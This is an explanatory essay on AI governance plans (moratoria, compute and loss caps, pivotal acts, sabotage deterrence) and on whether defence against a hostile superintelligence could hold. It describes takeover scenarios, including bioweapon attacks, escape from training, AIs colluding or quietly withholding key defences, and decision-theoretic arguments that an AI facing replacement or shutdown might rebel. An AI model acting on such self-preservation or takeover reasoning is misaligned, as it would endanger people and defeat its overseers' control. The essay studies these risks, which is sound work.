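People who think voluntary restraint is too weak have proposed a moratorium, an enforced halt to AI development above some level of capability. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) distinguish an "Off Switch" from a "Halt". The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let governments stop dangerous AI development if they chose to. In a Halt, governments would use it to stop frontier development worldwide until researchers have good reason to believe they can resume without risking catastrophe. Barnett and Scher say a Halt might last decades.

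Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, which shifted its focus to policy and public communication in 2023. They now think building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction, because developers have no robust way to control it.

Because the proposal has two parts, governments can agree on the switch without first agreeing on the danger. An official who thinks extinction is far-fetched might still want to be able to stop a terrorist group from training a model to design weapons. The switch would depend mainly on computer chips, because developers need many thousands of specialised ones to train a leading model. Governments could track where the chips are and check what large data centres use them for. They would also need to keep existing models from leaking and decide which computers to keep monitoring once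 a halt began.

Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three others. Under "Light-Touch", governments leave companies mostly alone, roughly as they did at the time of writing. In a "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development everywhere. Under "Threat of Sabotage", countries slow one another down by threatening to damage rival projects. Barnett and Scher rated each risk using their own judgement.

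| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a permanent dictatorship. Even their preferred plan has a medium rating for lock-in. They admit that the plan would be difficult to carry out, would delay the benefits of AI, and is incomplete, since someone eventually has to decide whether and how to start again.

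In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work. Such proposals usually tell countries to stop when tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as hacking, but armies want those abilities. Without a way to check compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too. This is a strong objection to a treaty that rests on promises. It is weaker against Barnett and Scher's proposal that governments first build the means of monitoring and enforcement, though it raises the question of why governments would agree to build them.

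Dario Amodei, who asked the industry to slow down in September 2026, still opposes a pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him calling one "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz points out that this objection seems to concern a pause by the United States, or by Anthropic, while China continues. It leaves open whether Amodei would want a pause that included everyone. His other reasons, that AI could do enormous good and that careful companies can build it safely, would also apply to a worldwide pause. Christiano, by contrast, thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to stop later, when stopping matters more.

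### Tools instead of replacements

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) would permit most AI development but rule out systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which he says is what makes artificial general intelligence dangerous. A chess program is intelligent but plays only chess. An assistant that can discuss anything but acts only when a person tells it to has generality without much autonomy. A system that matched the best humans in all three could replace people altogether, and Aguirre thinks nobody could control it.

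He would first require developers to measure and report the computing they use to train and run AI. Governments would then cap both amounts. The training cap would limit how capable a model can become, and the operating cap would limit how fast it can run. Security features in the chips could enforce the caps, much as those in modern phones already block unapproved software. Only a few companies make these chips, so regulators would not have to inspect everyone who uses computers.

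Aguirre would add strict legal liability for developers of systems that combine all three properties, making them pay for harm their systems cause even if they were careful. Makers of more limited systems, or "Tool AI," would have some protection, which would give companies a financial reason to build a medical tool, for example, rather than a general autonomous agent. Regulators would also demand stronger proof of safety for more dangerous systems. Aguirre expects Tool AI to deliver much of what people want from advanced AI, including better medicine and faster science.

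A rule limiting AI to tools would be hard to enforce. A programmer can turn a question-answering model into an agent fairly easily with a short program that carries out the model's suggestions and then asks it what to do next. Customers also pay for autonomy, because an agent that finishes a job alone saves more labour than one that keeps asking for approval. A cap on computing power avoids some of this difficulty, since it limits a model's intelligence regardless of how people use the model. Aguirre concedes that the main thing missing is political will.

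### Putting off superintelligence until 2040

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published a plan in July 2026 that would slow development for about a decade. Axios' *First look* reports that its six authors want a verified deal between the United States and China, and eventually all major powers. Kokotajlo, one of the six, thinks AI will probably take over all AI research by the end of 2028 if nobody intervenes. The plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, rests on four principles, which he summarised for Rodriguez:

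1. Buy time, by preventing an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems.
2. Make AI research transparent, so that outsiders can check how companies train their models and what values they put into them. Companies would still keep the model files and their customers' conversations private.
3. Spread AI widely, so that no single company or government ends up far ahead of everybody else.
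4. Make the progress reversible, in case the deal collapses.

Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would verify that it did. The plan estimates that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing is in large data centres that countries could declare. Verification hardware would cost a few billion dollars at first, and then perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the price of each new data centre. Somebody could still hide a project on smuggled chips, but the plan predicts that it would fall behind projects run openly.

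The countries would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI outperformed top human experts. They would put these systems to work on alignment and extend the pause until the problem was solved. Kokotajlo isn't sure a decade would be enough for human researchers alone. He thinks a billion expert-level AI systems thinking a hundred times faster could plausibly finish in a few years, if they were aligned themselves. The plan therefore depends on alignment training working fairly well at the human level, where researchers have a better chance of catching mistakes.

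Under a simple pause, companies would keep building data centres, so if the deal broke down, they could race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing. A training run that takes 100 days today would take one day on 100 times as many chips, if the work divided perfectly. Under the plan's principle of reversibility, the countries would therefore destroy the data centres built since the deal, which would return everyone roughly to where they started.

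It is hard to believe that governments would destroy the new data centres. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037, so by then the data centres would be running most of the economy. A government that destroyed them would impoverish its citizens when it felt most threatened, and it would have to trust its rivals to do the same. The clause might deter governments from breaking the deal, but only if they expected one another to carry it out.

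Plan A puts the chance that something like it happens at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo estimates a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together these imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe. He told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably won't listen. He thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. If much of China's progress builds on American progress, as he believes, slowing American companies would also slow China, which would weaken Amodei's objection.

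### Why limits on computing power weaken

Most of these plans would base restrictions on computing power, because regulators can count chips and estimate how many calculations a training run performs, but cannot easily measure intelligence. However, better algorithms let developers get the same ability from fewer calculations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

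Suppose a government caps training at 10^26 calculations because it considers models that currently need more than that too dangerous. If training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, after t years a developer will need only about 10^26 / 6^t calculations to build the least capable models the government meant to forbid.

| Years after the cap | Calculations needed for the forbidden model | What the cap now permits, measured by the original methods |
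|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^28 |

To keep capability constant, the government would have to divide the cap by six every year and watch many more people. If the forbidden model needed 20,000 chips for several months at first, after three years it would need about 93 chips for the same time, and far more organisations can get 93 chips.

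This has already begun to affect real thresholds. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. He reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training. A cap at that level would not have blocked them.

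But he also calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which matters for the sixfold figure. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running many experiments, which need chips. A cap on only the final training run would not affect this work, but a cap on a company's total research computing would probably slow it. The table assumes that the cap doesn't slow research, so it shows the worst case for the cap.

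Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, consider what such a limit on research should cover. Limiting everything an AI company does would be simple and effective, but it would also reduce the computing power available for safety research and for customers. Excluding those uses gives companies a reason to relabel their work. For example, a company could describe an effort to make its model better at finding faults in code as safety research, which would be partly true. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let harmful work escape the limit.

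In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggests measuring a model's pretraining loss instead of its computing. Pretraining loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, in writing it has not seen before. A model with a loss of L, in natural logarithms, gives the correct token a geometric average probability of e^(−L). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a probability of 37 per cent, and GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91, or 40 per cent. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, a model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47 per cent, began answering long-standing questions in mathematics.

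Pachocki proposes that companies agree on a limit to how low a model's loss can go, and keep to it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for reading models' written reasoning. They would then set a lower limit. Developers could not evade the limit by improving their algorithms, because the improvement would show up in the loss. But nobody knows beforehand which abilities will appear at which loss. Pachocki expects new ones between 0.70 and 0.68, and says that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be.

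Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously. A limit on loss alone would have missed almost all of that progress. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their loss figures hard to compare. A limit on loss would work better alongside limits on computing and tests of dangerous abilities than as a replacement for them.

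### Getting there first

If nobody can stop the development of superintelligence, perhaps a careful group could build it first. Friendly AI was such a plan. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even a few people refuse. A majoritarian strategy needs most of some large group, such as a legislature or the world's governments, and a local strategy needs only enough talent and money in one place. Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies unworkable and warned that majoritarian ones take a lot of time and effort.

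Friendly AI can be a local strategy if the first superintelligence is strong enough to protect everyone from those that come later. Otherwise, every later developer also has to build a friendly one, and the strategy becomes unanimous. Whether a moratorium is majoritarian or unanimous depends on how much computing it takes to train a dangerous model. When only a few companies can train one, cooperation among a few governments may be enough. As the computing required falls, more people have to hold back, and the moratorium becomes closer to a unanimous strategy.

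Daniel Dewey's *Long-Term Strategies for Ending Existential Risk from Fast Takeoff* (2015) explains why somebody might want to end the danger altogether. "Fast takeoff" means that an AI goes quickly from modest to vastly superhuman ability. If each project that tries to build such an AI has a probability p of causing extinction, independently of the others, humanity's chance of surviving n projects is (1 − p)^n. If p is 2 per cent, the chance is 98 per cent after one project, 82 per cent after ten, and 49 per cent after 35. Making each project safer helps, but the chance of survival still falls towards zero as long as new projects keep starting.

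Dewey found four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end this period. One is international coordination, which could include a moratorium. The other three give somebody a decisive advantage. A "sovereign" AI would act on its own judgement to prevent disasters. In an "AI-empowered project", people would stay in charge and use a powerful AI to do the same. A project might also gain the advantage through some other technology. In all three cases, whoever succeeded would decide for everyone else, which is a much greater imposition than a speed limit that applies to all.

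The careful group also has a harder task than careless rivals, because it must solve alignment as well as build superintelligence. A government could try to offset this disadvantage with funding, as in the US National Project, but Barnett and Scher doubt that this would work. The project would have to stay ahead of other countries without starting a war, keep its discoveries from terrorists, and avoid a takeover by its own leaders.

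Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would attack such a project before it was finished. They imagine a large American facility in the desert, visible to satellites, where many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. They see no reason to expect China to wait, since it would face domination if the project succeeded and perhaps extinction if the Americans lost control of the AI.

### The pivotal act

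Even if a careful group builds a safe AI, other developers could build an unsafe one the following year, so some people want the group to use its AI to stop them. A pivotal act is a single action that prevents anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. A common example is destroying the specialised chips in all other developers' data centres. People who favour such acts usually believe that defence against a hostile superintelligence must fail, so the only safe world is one where none exists.

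In 2022 the researcher Andrew Critch set out the argument that he had heard from dozens of people:

1. Artificial general intelligence could kill everybody unless its makers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe one lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AI to shut the other projects down by force.

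Critch accepted the two premises, though he wanted the second to refer to what the world allows instead of what one group allows, but he denied that the conclusion followed. He argued that before the group had such an AI, the group would probably have developed other surprising abilities, which it could show to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation, so no company would have to police the world alone.

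He also thought the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. A company that intended to disable its competitors would need to hire people who could tolerate conflict with the rest of the world. Such people would find it hard to cooperate with other institutions, and as the company grew they would begin to distrust one another. If they got a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it quickly, before somebody stopped them. Competitors would learn of the plan from employees who left, fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and take more risks to get ahead.

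Critch thought humanity should develop the ability to destroy dangerous hardware, for use in emergencies such as an AI escaping onto the internet. But he objected to AI companies being the ones planning to use it.

Defenders of pivotal acts replied that gradual steps will not lead from the present to safety. Many plans sound helpful, they argued, but all of them combined could still fail to end the danger, and asking which event would end it forces people to be specific. A critic answered that engineers rarely make complex systems safe through one heroic intervention. They protect a nuclear power station with many layers, each of which stops some failures from spreading. The defenders considered this argument too general to settle the matter, since advanced AI may be an exception.

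Even if the defenders' reply shows that some decisive change is necessary, it doesn't show that a company should make that change in secret, so Critch's main objection still stands. Barnett and Scher's Off Switch is one way to accept both points, because governments would openly build the ability to stop AI development, and using it would be a decisive change.

The events of 2026 partly bear out Critch's hope that demonstrations would persuade outsiders. Within two months of the Hugging Face break-in, the leaders of several large AI companies had supported a slowdown, although President Trump had not. One commenter on Critch's argument described a trade-off in which a group with less technical ability needs more political ability, and vice versa. A group that could build a perfectly obedient superintelligence in a basement would need nobody's permission, and a world government would need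 no special technology, but everybody else needs some of each ability.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a standoff in which several countries could stop any AI project that threatened them all. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first because the other would strike back. The strategy is also offensive in the security sense, because it relies on the threat of attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and his coauthors are Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta.

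If one country raced to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would have reason to disable the project, for fear that it would succeed or lose control of the AI. They could begin with spying, move on to secret interference and, in the extreme, attack its facilities. A country that expected this would have little reason to start. This deterrent would not require a treaty or mutual trust, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superpowers are already in roughly this position.

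To keep the standoff stable, countries would need to tell one another which actions would provoke which responses, so that nobody mistook a limited operation for the start of a war. They should build large data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish a dangerous project from a service that answers customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise against burying data centres to protect them. They compare this advice to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, out of the same fear that critics later had about Reagan's shield.

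Inspection matters because an AI project's builders and their rivals may disagree about how dangerous it is. Let q be the probability that a rival's project ends in disaster for a country, H the harm of that disaster, and S the expense and harm of sabotage, including any retaliation. If sabotage is sure to work, it looks worthwhile when q × H is greater than S, or q is greater than S / H. With H at 100 and S at 5, the threshold is 5 per cent. If the builders put the danger at 2 per cent and their rivals put it at 10, the builders would carry on, believing they had provoked nobody, and their rivals would attack. Nuclear deterrence suffers less from this problem because everyone can recognise a missile launch, whereas no obvious event marks the moment when an AI project becomes intolerable.

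Another reason Barnett and Scher find the standoff fragile is that countries must be able to see and damage one another's projects. Security at the leading projects must therefore be weak enough for foreign governments to get in but strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing the models. Few organisations could achieve security between those two levels, especially if AI kept improving the tools of both attackers and defenders. They also rate the risk of war as high, because sabotage might prompt retaliation that spread well beyond AI.

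Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades. They expect the threat of sabotage to give countries leverage to demand inspections, which would let all of them build more capable AI without fear of attack. This could turn deterrence into something close to Barnett and Scher's preferred agreement. The change would have to happen while dangerous projects were still large enough to find. If the amount of computing they need keeps falling, a project that fills a conspicuous data centre today might eventually fit on one floor of an office building, and no rival could be sure it wasn't there.

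## Whether defence can hold

If dangerous AI projects eventually become small enough to hide, limits on development will miss some of them, and people will need protection against whatever those projects build. How well that protection works depends on the offence-defence balance. In 2012 Dai assumed that attackers have the advantage almost everywhere outside cryptography. Others have since tried to work out whether attackers would have the advantage in a conflict with advanced AI.

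### One weak front

Eli Tyre (2023), in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, examined Yudkowsky's view that nobody can defeat a superintelligence that is trying to kill them, so that only a pivotal act can keep people safe. In Yudkowsky's example, a superintelligence emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then persuades somebody to mix the proteins that arrive. The mixture builds microscopic machines that spread through the air and kill everyone at once. Tyre noticed that this imaginary weapon is hard to defend against, rewards intelligence more than resources, and costs almost nothing. He thought the case for a pivotal act depended on the existence of some weapon like it. With the steps separated, the reasoning is:

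1. In at least one kind of conflict, attacking is easier than defending, or a more intelligent side beats a better-equipped one.
2. Someone can prepare for that kind of conflict cheaply or in secret.
3. An attacker can choose which kind of conflict to start.
4. If no kind of conflict has these properties now, new technology will soon produce one that does.
5. Therefore defence will eventually fail against an AI that wants to attack.

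Intelligence probably matters more in some conflicts than in others. Tyre imagines two AIs fighting with fleets of drones, and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent one would need. In a model devised by the engineer Frederick Lanchester during the First World War, a fleet's strength is the effectiveness of each drone multiplied by the square of their number, as long as every drone can fire at every other. If better tactics made one AI's drones four times as effective, its opponent could compensate with twice as many. Hacking may be different, because if only the smarter AI can recognise a certain flaw, a thousand copies of the other may all miss it.

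Expensive weapons are easier to ban. People can do little to stop a nuclear missile after launch, yet only about nine countries have nuclear weapons, largely because uranium is scarce and bombs are complicated to make. If anyone could make a nuclear explosion from household materials, a ban would be hopeless. Banning a weapon designed by an AI would be a defensive strategy because it would not target the AI itself, but governments would have to foresee the weapon before anyone used it.

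In this argument, the defender is at a disadvantage because the attacker can choose where to strike. Suppose people have to defend ten independent fronts, such as computer networks, the water supply and public health, and each has a 95 per cent chance of holding. The chance that all ten hold is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, each front would need a 99.5 per cent chance of holding.

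An attacker who can see which front is weakest doesn't need to try them all. Suppose nine of the fronts would hold 99 per cent of the time and the tenth would hold only half the time. An attack on a randomly chosen front would succeed about 6 per cent of the time, but an attack on the weakest would succeed 50 per cent of the time. Spending more on the nine strong fronts would not change the 50 per cent figure.

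Barten and Martin call a version of this the "single domain theorem". If attackers can win in just one field, and winning there is enough to take over, the whole defence fails. Barnett and Scher similarly object that defence would have to work in every relevant field. By Barten and Martin's estimate, which they call speculative, attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security, while the balance in propaganda is unclear.

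Even defences that succeed in every area might later fail. Phalanxes dominated battlefields until cavalry had stirrups, and armoured knights dominated until longbows and firearms. Tyre expects each new generation of AI to open new fields of technology within months, "re-rolling the dice" each time. If a generation lasted four months and each had a 5 per cent chance of making some decisive attack possible, the chance of getting through five years without one would be 0.95^15, or 46 per cent. Tyre acknowledges that new inventions also help defenders. Convoys ended the advantage that submarines had over merchant ships, but this took time, and the side under attack had to survive long enough to organise them.

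### When one breach is not enough

In the example with ten fronts, the attacker has a 40 per cent chance of breaking through at least one. That is the defender's chance of losing only if the attacker needs just one breach to win. If the attacker has to break through several fronts, the same defences are much more likely to succeed.

| Fronts the attacker must break | Chance of success if each front holds 95 per cent of the time |
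|---|---|
| At least one | 40 per cent |
| At least two | 8.6 per cent |
| At least three | 1.2 per cent |

Many breaches in past wars did not decide the outcome. German submarines came close to cutting off Allied shipping in the Atlantic during the First World War, but Germany still lost. One reader told Tyre that by his reasoning Russia should have overrun Ukraine easily, because it could choose among many ways of attacking.

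Tyre was unsure what to make of this but suggested two answers. Most attackers want to take something from their victims rather than wipe them out, and Russia could have destroyed Ukraine with nuclear weapons if that had been its aim. History may also be a biased sample, because when one side has an overwhelming advantage, the war ends quickly or never starts, so people mostly remember the balanced wars.

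The second answer makes history a poor guide in either direction, because it explains away the evidence for defence without supplying any for attack. The first leaves out that using nuclear weapons would have seriously harmed Russia's own interests, which gave it a reason to hold back. That may be part of why Ukraine survived.

Attackers may also have to succeed several times in a row. Barten and Martin describe a takeover in which an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades somebody to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to fire again unless people obey. Defenders have to stop only one of these steps. If each of the four had a 70 per cent chance of working, the whole plan would work 24 per cent of the time. A plan with twenty such steps would almost never work, so this one is dangerous mainly because it is short.

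The argument from the attacker's choice is strongest if some attack is both short and sufficient on its own. A new pathogen is the usual candidate. It is much less clear that hacking alone would be enough, unless it gave the attacker control of weapons or of nearly everything else at once.

### How the balance changes with investment

The balance between attack and defence in a field also depends on how much both sides invest. AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that equal increases in investment can help the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they called offensive-then-defensive scaling.

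As a simplified example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with the same probability x, independently of each other. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it alone finds. The probability of this for any given flaw is x(1 − x).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, on average | Chance that it can use at least one |
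|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 9 | over 99.9 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 25 | over 99.9 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 9 | over 99.9 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 1 | 63 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.1 | 10 per cent |

Better tools for finding flaws help the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, and after that they help the defender. But if one flaw is enough to break in, the defender gets almost no benefit until the tools are nearly perfect, which strengthens the case for formal verification.

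The example also assumes that the defender repairs the flaws it finds. If it repaired only 4 per cent of them, the rate of public fixes in Project Glasswing, and both sides could find 99 per cent of the flaws, the attacker could still use about 95 of the 100 flaws. Better tools for finding flaws would then help only the attacker.

Maxwell Tabarrok made a broader claim in a 2023 essay, *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*. The claim is plausible because a new technology usually reaches both sides, so their gains tend to cancel out. Anyone who predicts that AI will overturn the balance should explain why it would be an exception.

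However, past wars were fought between humans of roughly equal intelligence, so they provide no evidence about what happens when one side is far smarter. A balance that is stable over a century can also be very uneven for a year, as it was before the convoys, and a superintelligence might need only one such year.

### If defenders also have strong AI

In *AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1 comes to control most of the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until nearly everyone has caught them, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones then hunt down most of the survivors. Buterin expects slower technological progress than the scenario assumes, but he accepted its pace for the sake of argument and asked why only the attacker seems to benefit from it.

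In the same scenario, scientists have cured cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin finds it implausible that a world with such medicine would have no better protection from germs than today's. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings. Sensors that read unfamiliar genetic material would make it very hard for a dozen new diseases to spread unnoticed, even if each was harmless until the spray arrived.

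Buterin makes a similar argument about hacking. He expects developers to find nearly all the bugs in critical code, assuming good tools are widely available and not just in the attacker's hands. In the scenario, 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI think at 2,400 times human speed. If together they could not produce secure code for the systems that keep people alive, he thinks superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario assumes.

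He names three conditions that his defences depend on:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control all of them.
- Consensus-1 cannot hack every country's defences at once.
- Consensus-1 does not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Buterin says a full biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, and that his argument does not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules). But he thinks defence can succeed without a clean victory. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high probability that its attack would partly fail could deter it from attacking.

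### What an AI has to lose

Whether a likely failure deters an AI depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Let G be its gain from a successful attack, L its loss from a failed one, and p the probability of success. If it gets nothing either way by staying peaceful, attacking pays on average when

p × G − (1 − p) × L > 0, or p > L / (G + L)

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 20, the AI should attack only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of success. In the example with ten fronts, the attacker's chance was 40 per cent even when one breach was enough to win, so those defences would deter this AI, although they would fail quite often if it attacked. Defenders who can rely on deterrence need to hold only a little over a third of the time, rather than almost always.

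But if L is 0, the threshold is also 0, and the AI should attack if it has any chance of success. L may be 0 for an AI that expects its developer to delete it next month, since a failed attack would leave it no worse off. Barten and Martin quote the philosopher Toby Ord, who suggests that a model facing replacement within months may have to rebel as soon as it has any chance of winning.

So the value of staying peaceful, W, also matters, and the threshold becomes (L + W) / (G + L). In the table, G is fixed at 10 and L at 20.

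| What the AI expects if it does not attack | W | Chance of success above which attacking pays |
|---|---|---|
| A share of what people gain from AI | 7 | 90 per cent |
| No change | 0 | 67 per cent |
| Probable replacement | −15 | 17 per cent |
| Destruction, as bad as a failed attack | −20 | Any chance at all |

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) considers an AI that values each time step 1 per cent less than the one before and faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at every step. If it receives one unit of value per step, it expects about 50 units in total, compared with 100 if there were no danger of shutdown. If a failed attack left it with nothing, attacking to remove the danger would have the higher expected value whenever the chance of success was above about one half. The paper also proves that if an AI loses nothing by attempting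 a takeover, no stable cooperation is possible, because a rational government would expect the attempt and strike first.

The same paper finds that an AI whose goals count harm to people as a cost has no rational reason for confrontation. Deterrence therefore depends partly on defence, which can make an attack less likely to succeed, and partly on the AI's goals, which affect what it would gain or lose by attacking.

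Deterrence can fail even if the odds favour the defender, because the AI has to estimate them correctly. If its real chance of success is 40 per cent but it believes it is 70, it will attack. Barten and Martin think an early AI might well be overconfident, or might not fully understand its situation. The models that broke into real companies in 2026 had already shown that an AI can interpret evidence selectively in a way that lets it continue its task.

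### Whose side the second-strongest AI would be on

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepted that careful preparation could foil any particular plan of attack, and that a friendly rival AI could prepare quickly enough. But he expected no such rival to exist. In the scenario's worse ending, nobody has learned to make an AI loyal to anyone, and the leading American company's AIs use their early lead to absorb or crush its competitors. By the time the sensors and filters are needed, the only AIs that could design them work for Consensus-1.

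In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski added that AIs planning a takeover could fail to produce whichever defence would stop them, or produce a poor version. Tom Davidson, who also studies AI takeover, thought people could notice this. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts thought of an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the developers would have reason to be suspicious and could train the AI differently.

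Kokotajlo doubted that such suspicions would lead anywhere, because an AI could run many impressive defensive projects and leave out only the ones that mattered. He said OpenAI's leaders could likewise do more to prevent a concentration of power in their own company, and outsiders can see that they haven't, but there is no consensus that this shows bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden answered that an AI company's staff would have much more influence over their AI than a few outside critics have over OpenAI, if all of them insisted. Kokotajlo agreed, but thought it more likely that the leaders would trust the AI and only a few junior employees would worry.

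They also disagreed about how big a lead would be decisive. Kokotajlo feared that friendly AIs six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to put a careful company more than three months behind. Davidson replied that an AI would need years to roll out the physical infrastructure for a takeover, so a delay of six months should matter little. The answer probably depends on the kind of attack, since a six-month lead could be decisive in finding a software flaw but would matter less in a contest to build factories.

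Having several strong AIs might also fail to protect people if all of them had bad goals. Finnveden expected the AIs to cooperate against humanity and share the gains. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't betray the others to people for a reward, since human courts and contracts make a promise of payment more credible than a promise from an AI planning a coup. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought people could not enforce any bargain with a superintelligence, which would break its side as soon as it no longer needed them. Finnveden thought it less than 50 per cent likely that people would make a good enough offer, even if such an offer would work.

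Kokotajlo also distinguished between preventing a sudden victory and winning the war that follows. France might keep its power grid running through a cyberattack, he wrote, but it would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. An AI that failed to kill everyone on the first day might lose some time but little else. The risk of partial failure deters an attacker only if people could still do it serious harm afterwards. For that, they would need power that the AI does not control, as Buterin's first condition requires.

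They therefore disagree less than they first seem to. Buterin himself says that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. Kokotajlo thinks this will happen unless somebody prevents it, while Buterin thinks policy can still decide whether it does. Buterin also says his arguments become stronger the longer powerful AI takes to arrive. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that events were moving at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's speed. If that continued, the mid-2030 attack would come in about 2033, giving defenders nearly three more years.

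### Persuasion

Kokotajlo's objection is particularly serious for the personal AI helpers that Buterin hopes will protect people from manipulation. Kokotajlo asked who would build them, since in the scenario the only company able to compete with the leader is Chinese, its AI is misaligned too, and American politicians would not trust it anyway.

Dai points out that even if a trustworthy company built the helpers, it would be much harder to train them to protect people from manipulation than to train an AI to manipulate people. Training a manipulator is a fairly simple optimisation problem, because the trainer can score each attempt by whether the target did what the manipulator wanted, such as clicking a link, sending money or changing their vote. Protection is harder to train because it isn't clear how to tell manipulation from useful information.

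Suppose a developer rewards an AI helper whenever its user keeps the same opinion after talking to a persuasive stranger. The helper could get a perfect score by dismissing every argument the user hears, including the good ones. If the developer instead rewards it when the user ends up with correct opinions, somebody has to decide which opinions are correct. That is possible for a rumour that a hospital has closed, but very difficult for the question of what makes a good life.

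Helpers could still be useful against much of the manipulation people face now. A criminal who pretends to be someone's bank makes a factual claim that a helper can check, and developers can train helpers on thousands of known frauds. The asymmetry matters most if a superintelligence uses true statements and subtle reasoning, or persuades somebody slowly over several years.

Yudkowsky thought recent experience already counted against hopes for defensive AI. Some people have developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, and in a comment on Buterin's argument he asked where to find the AI that talks people out of such delusions, and why nobody had built it beforehand. His question is more about incentives than technology, since a company earns money from a popular chatbot as soon as it launches but may find no one willing to pay for a cure until many people are ill.

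### Defending within the law

A defensive AI would also have to follow rules that a hostile AI could ignore. Barten and Martin point out that companies and governments, which must obey the law, would operate any defensive AI. A hostile AI could copy itself onto stolen servers, pay people with stolen money, and blackmail officials.

The limits on defence depend on who runs it. A private security company could protect its clients' computers but would have few legal powers elsewhere. A police AI could act only within its own country and only after somebody had broken the law, so it could do nothing about an AI that gained power entirely by legal means. A military AI could act abroad, but other countries might treat that as an act of war. Governments could relax these rules, but the new powers could threaten citizens.

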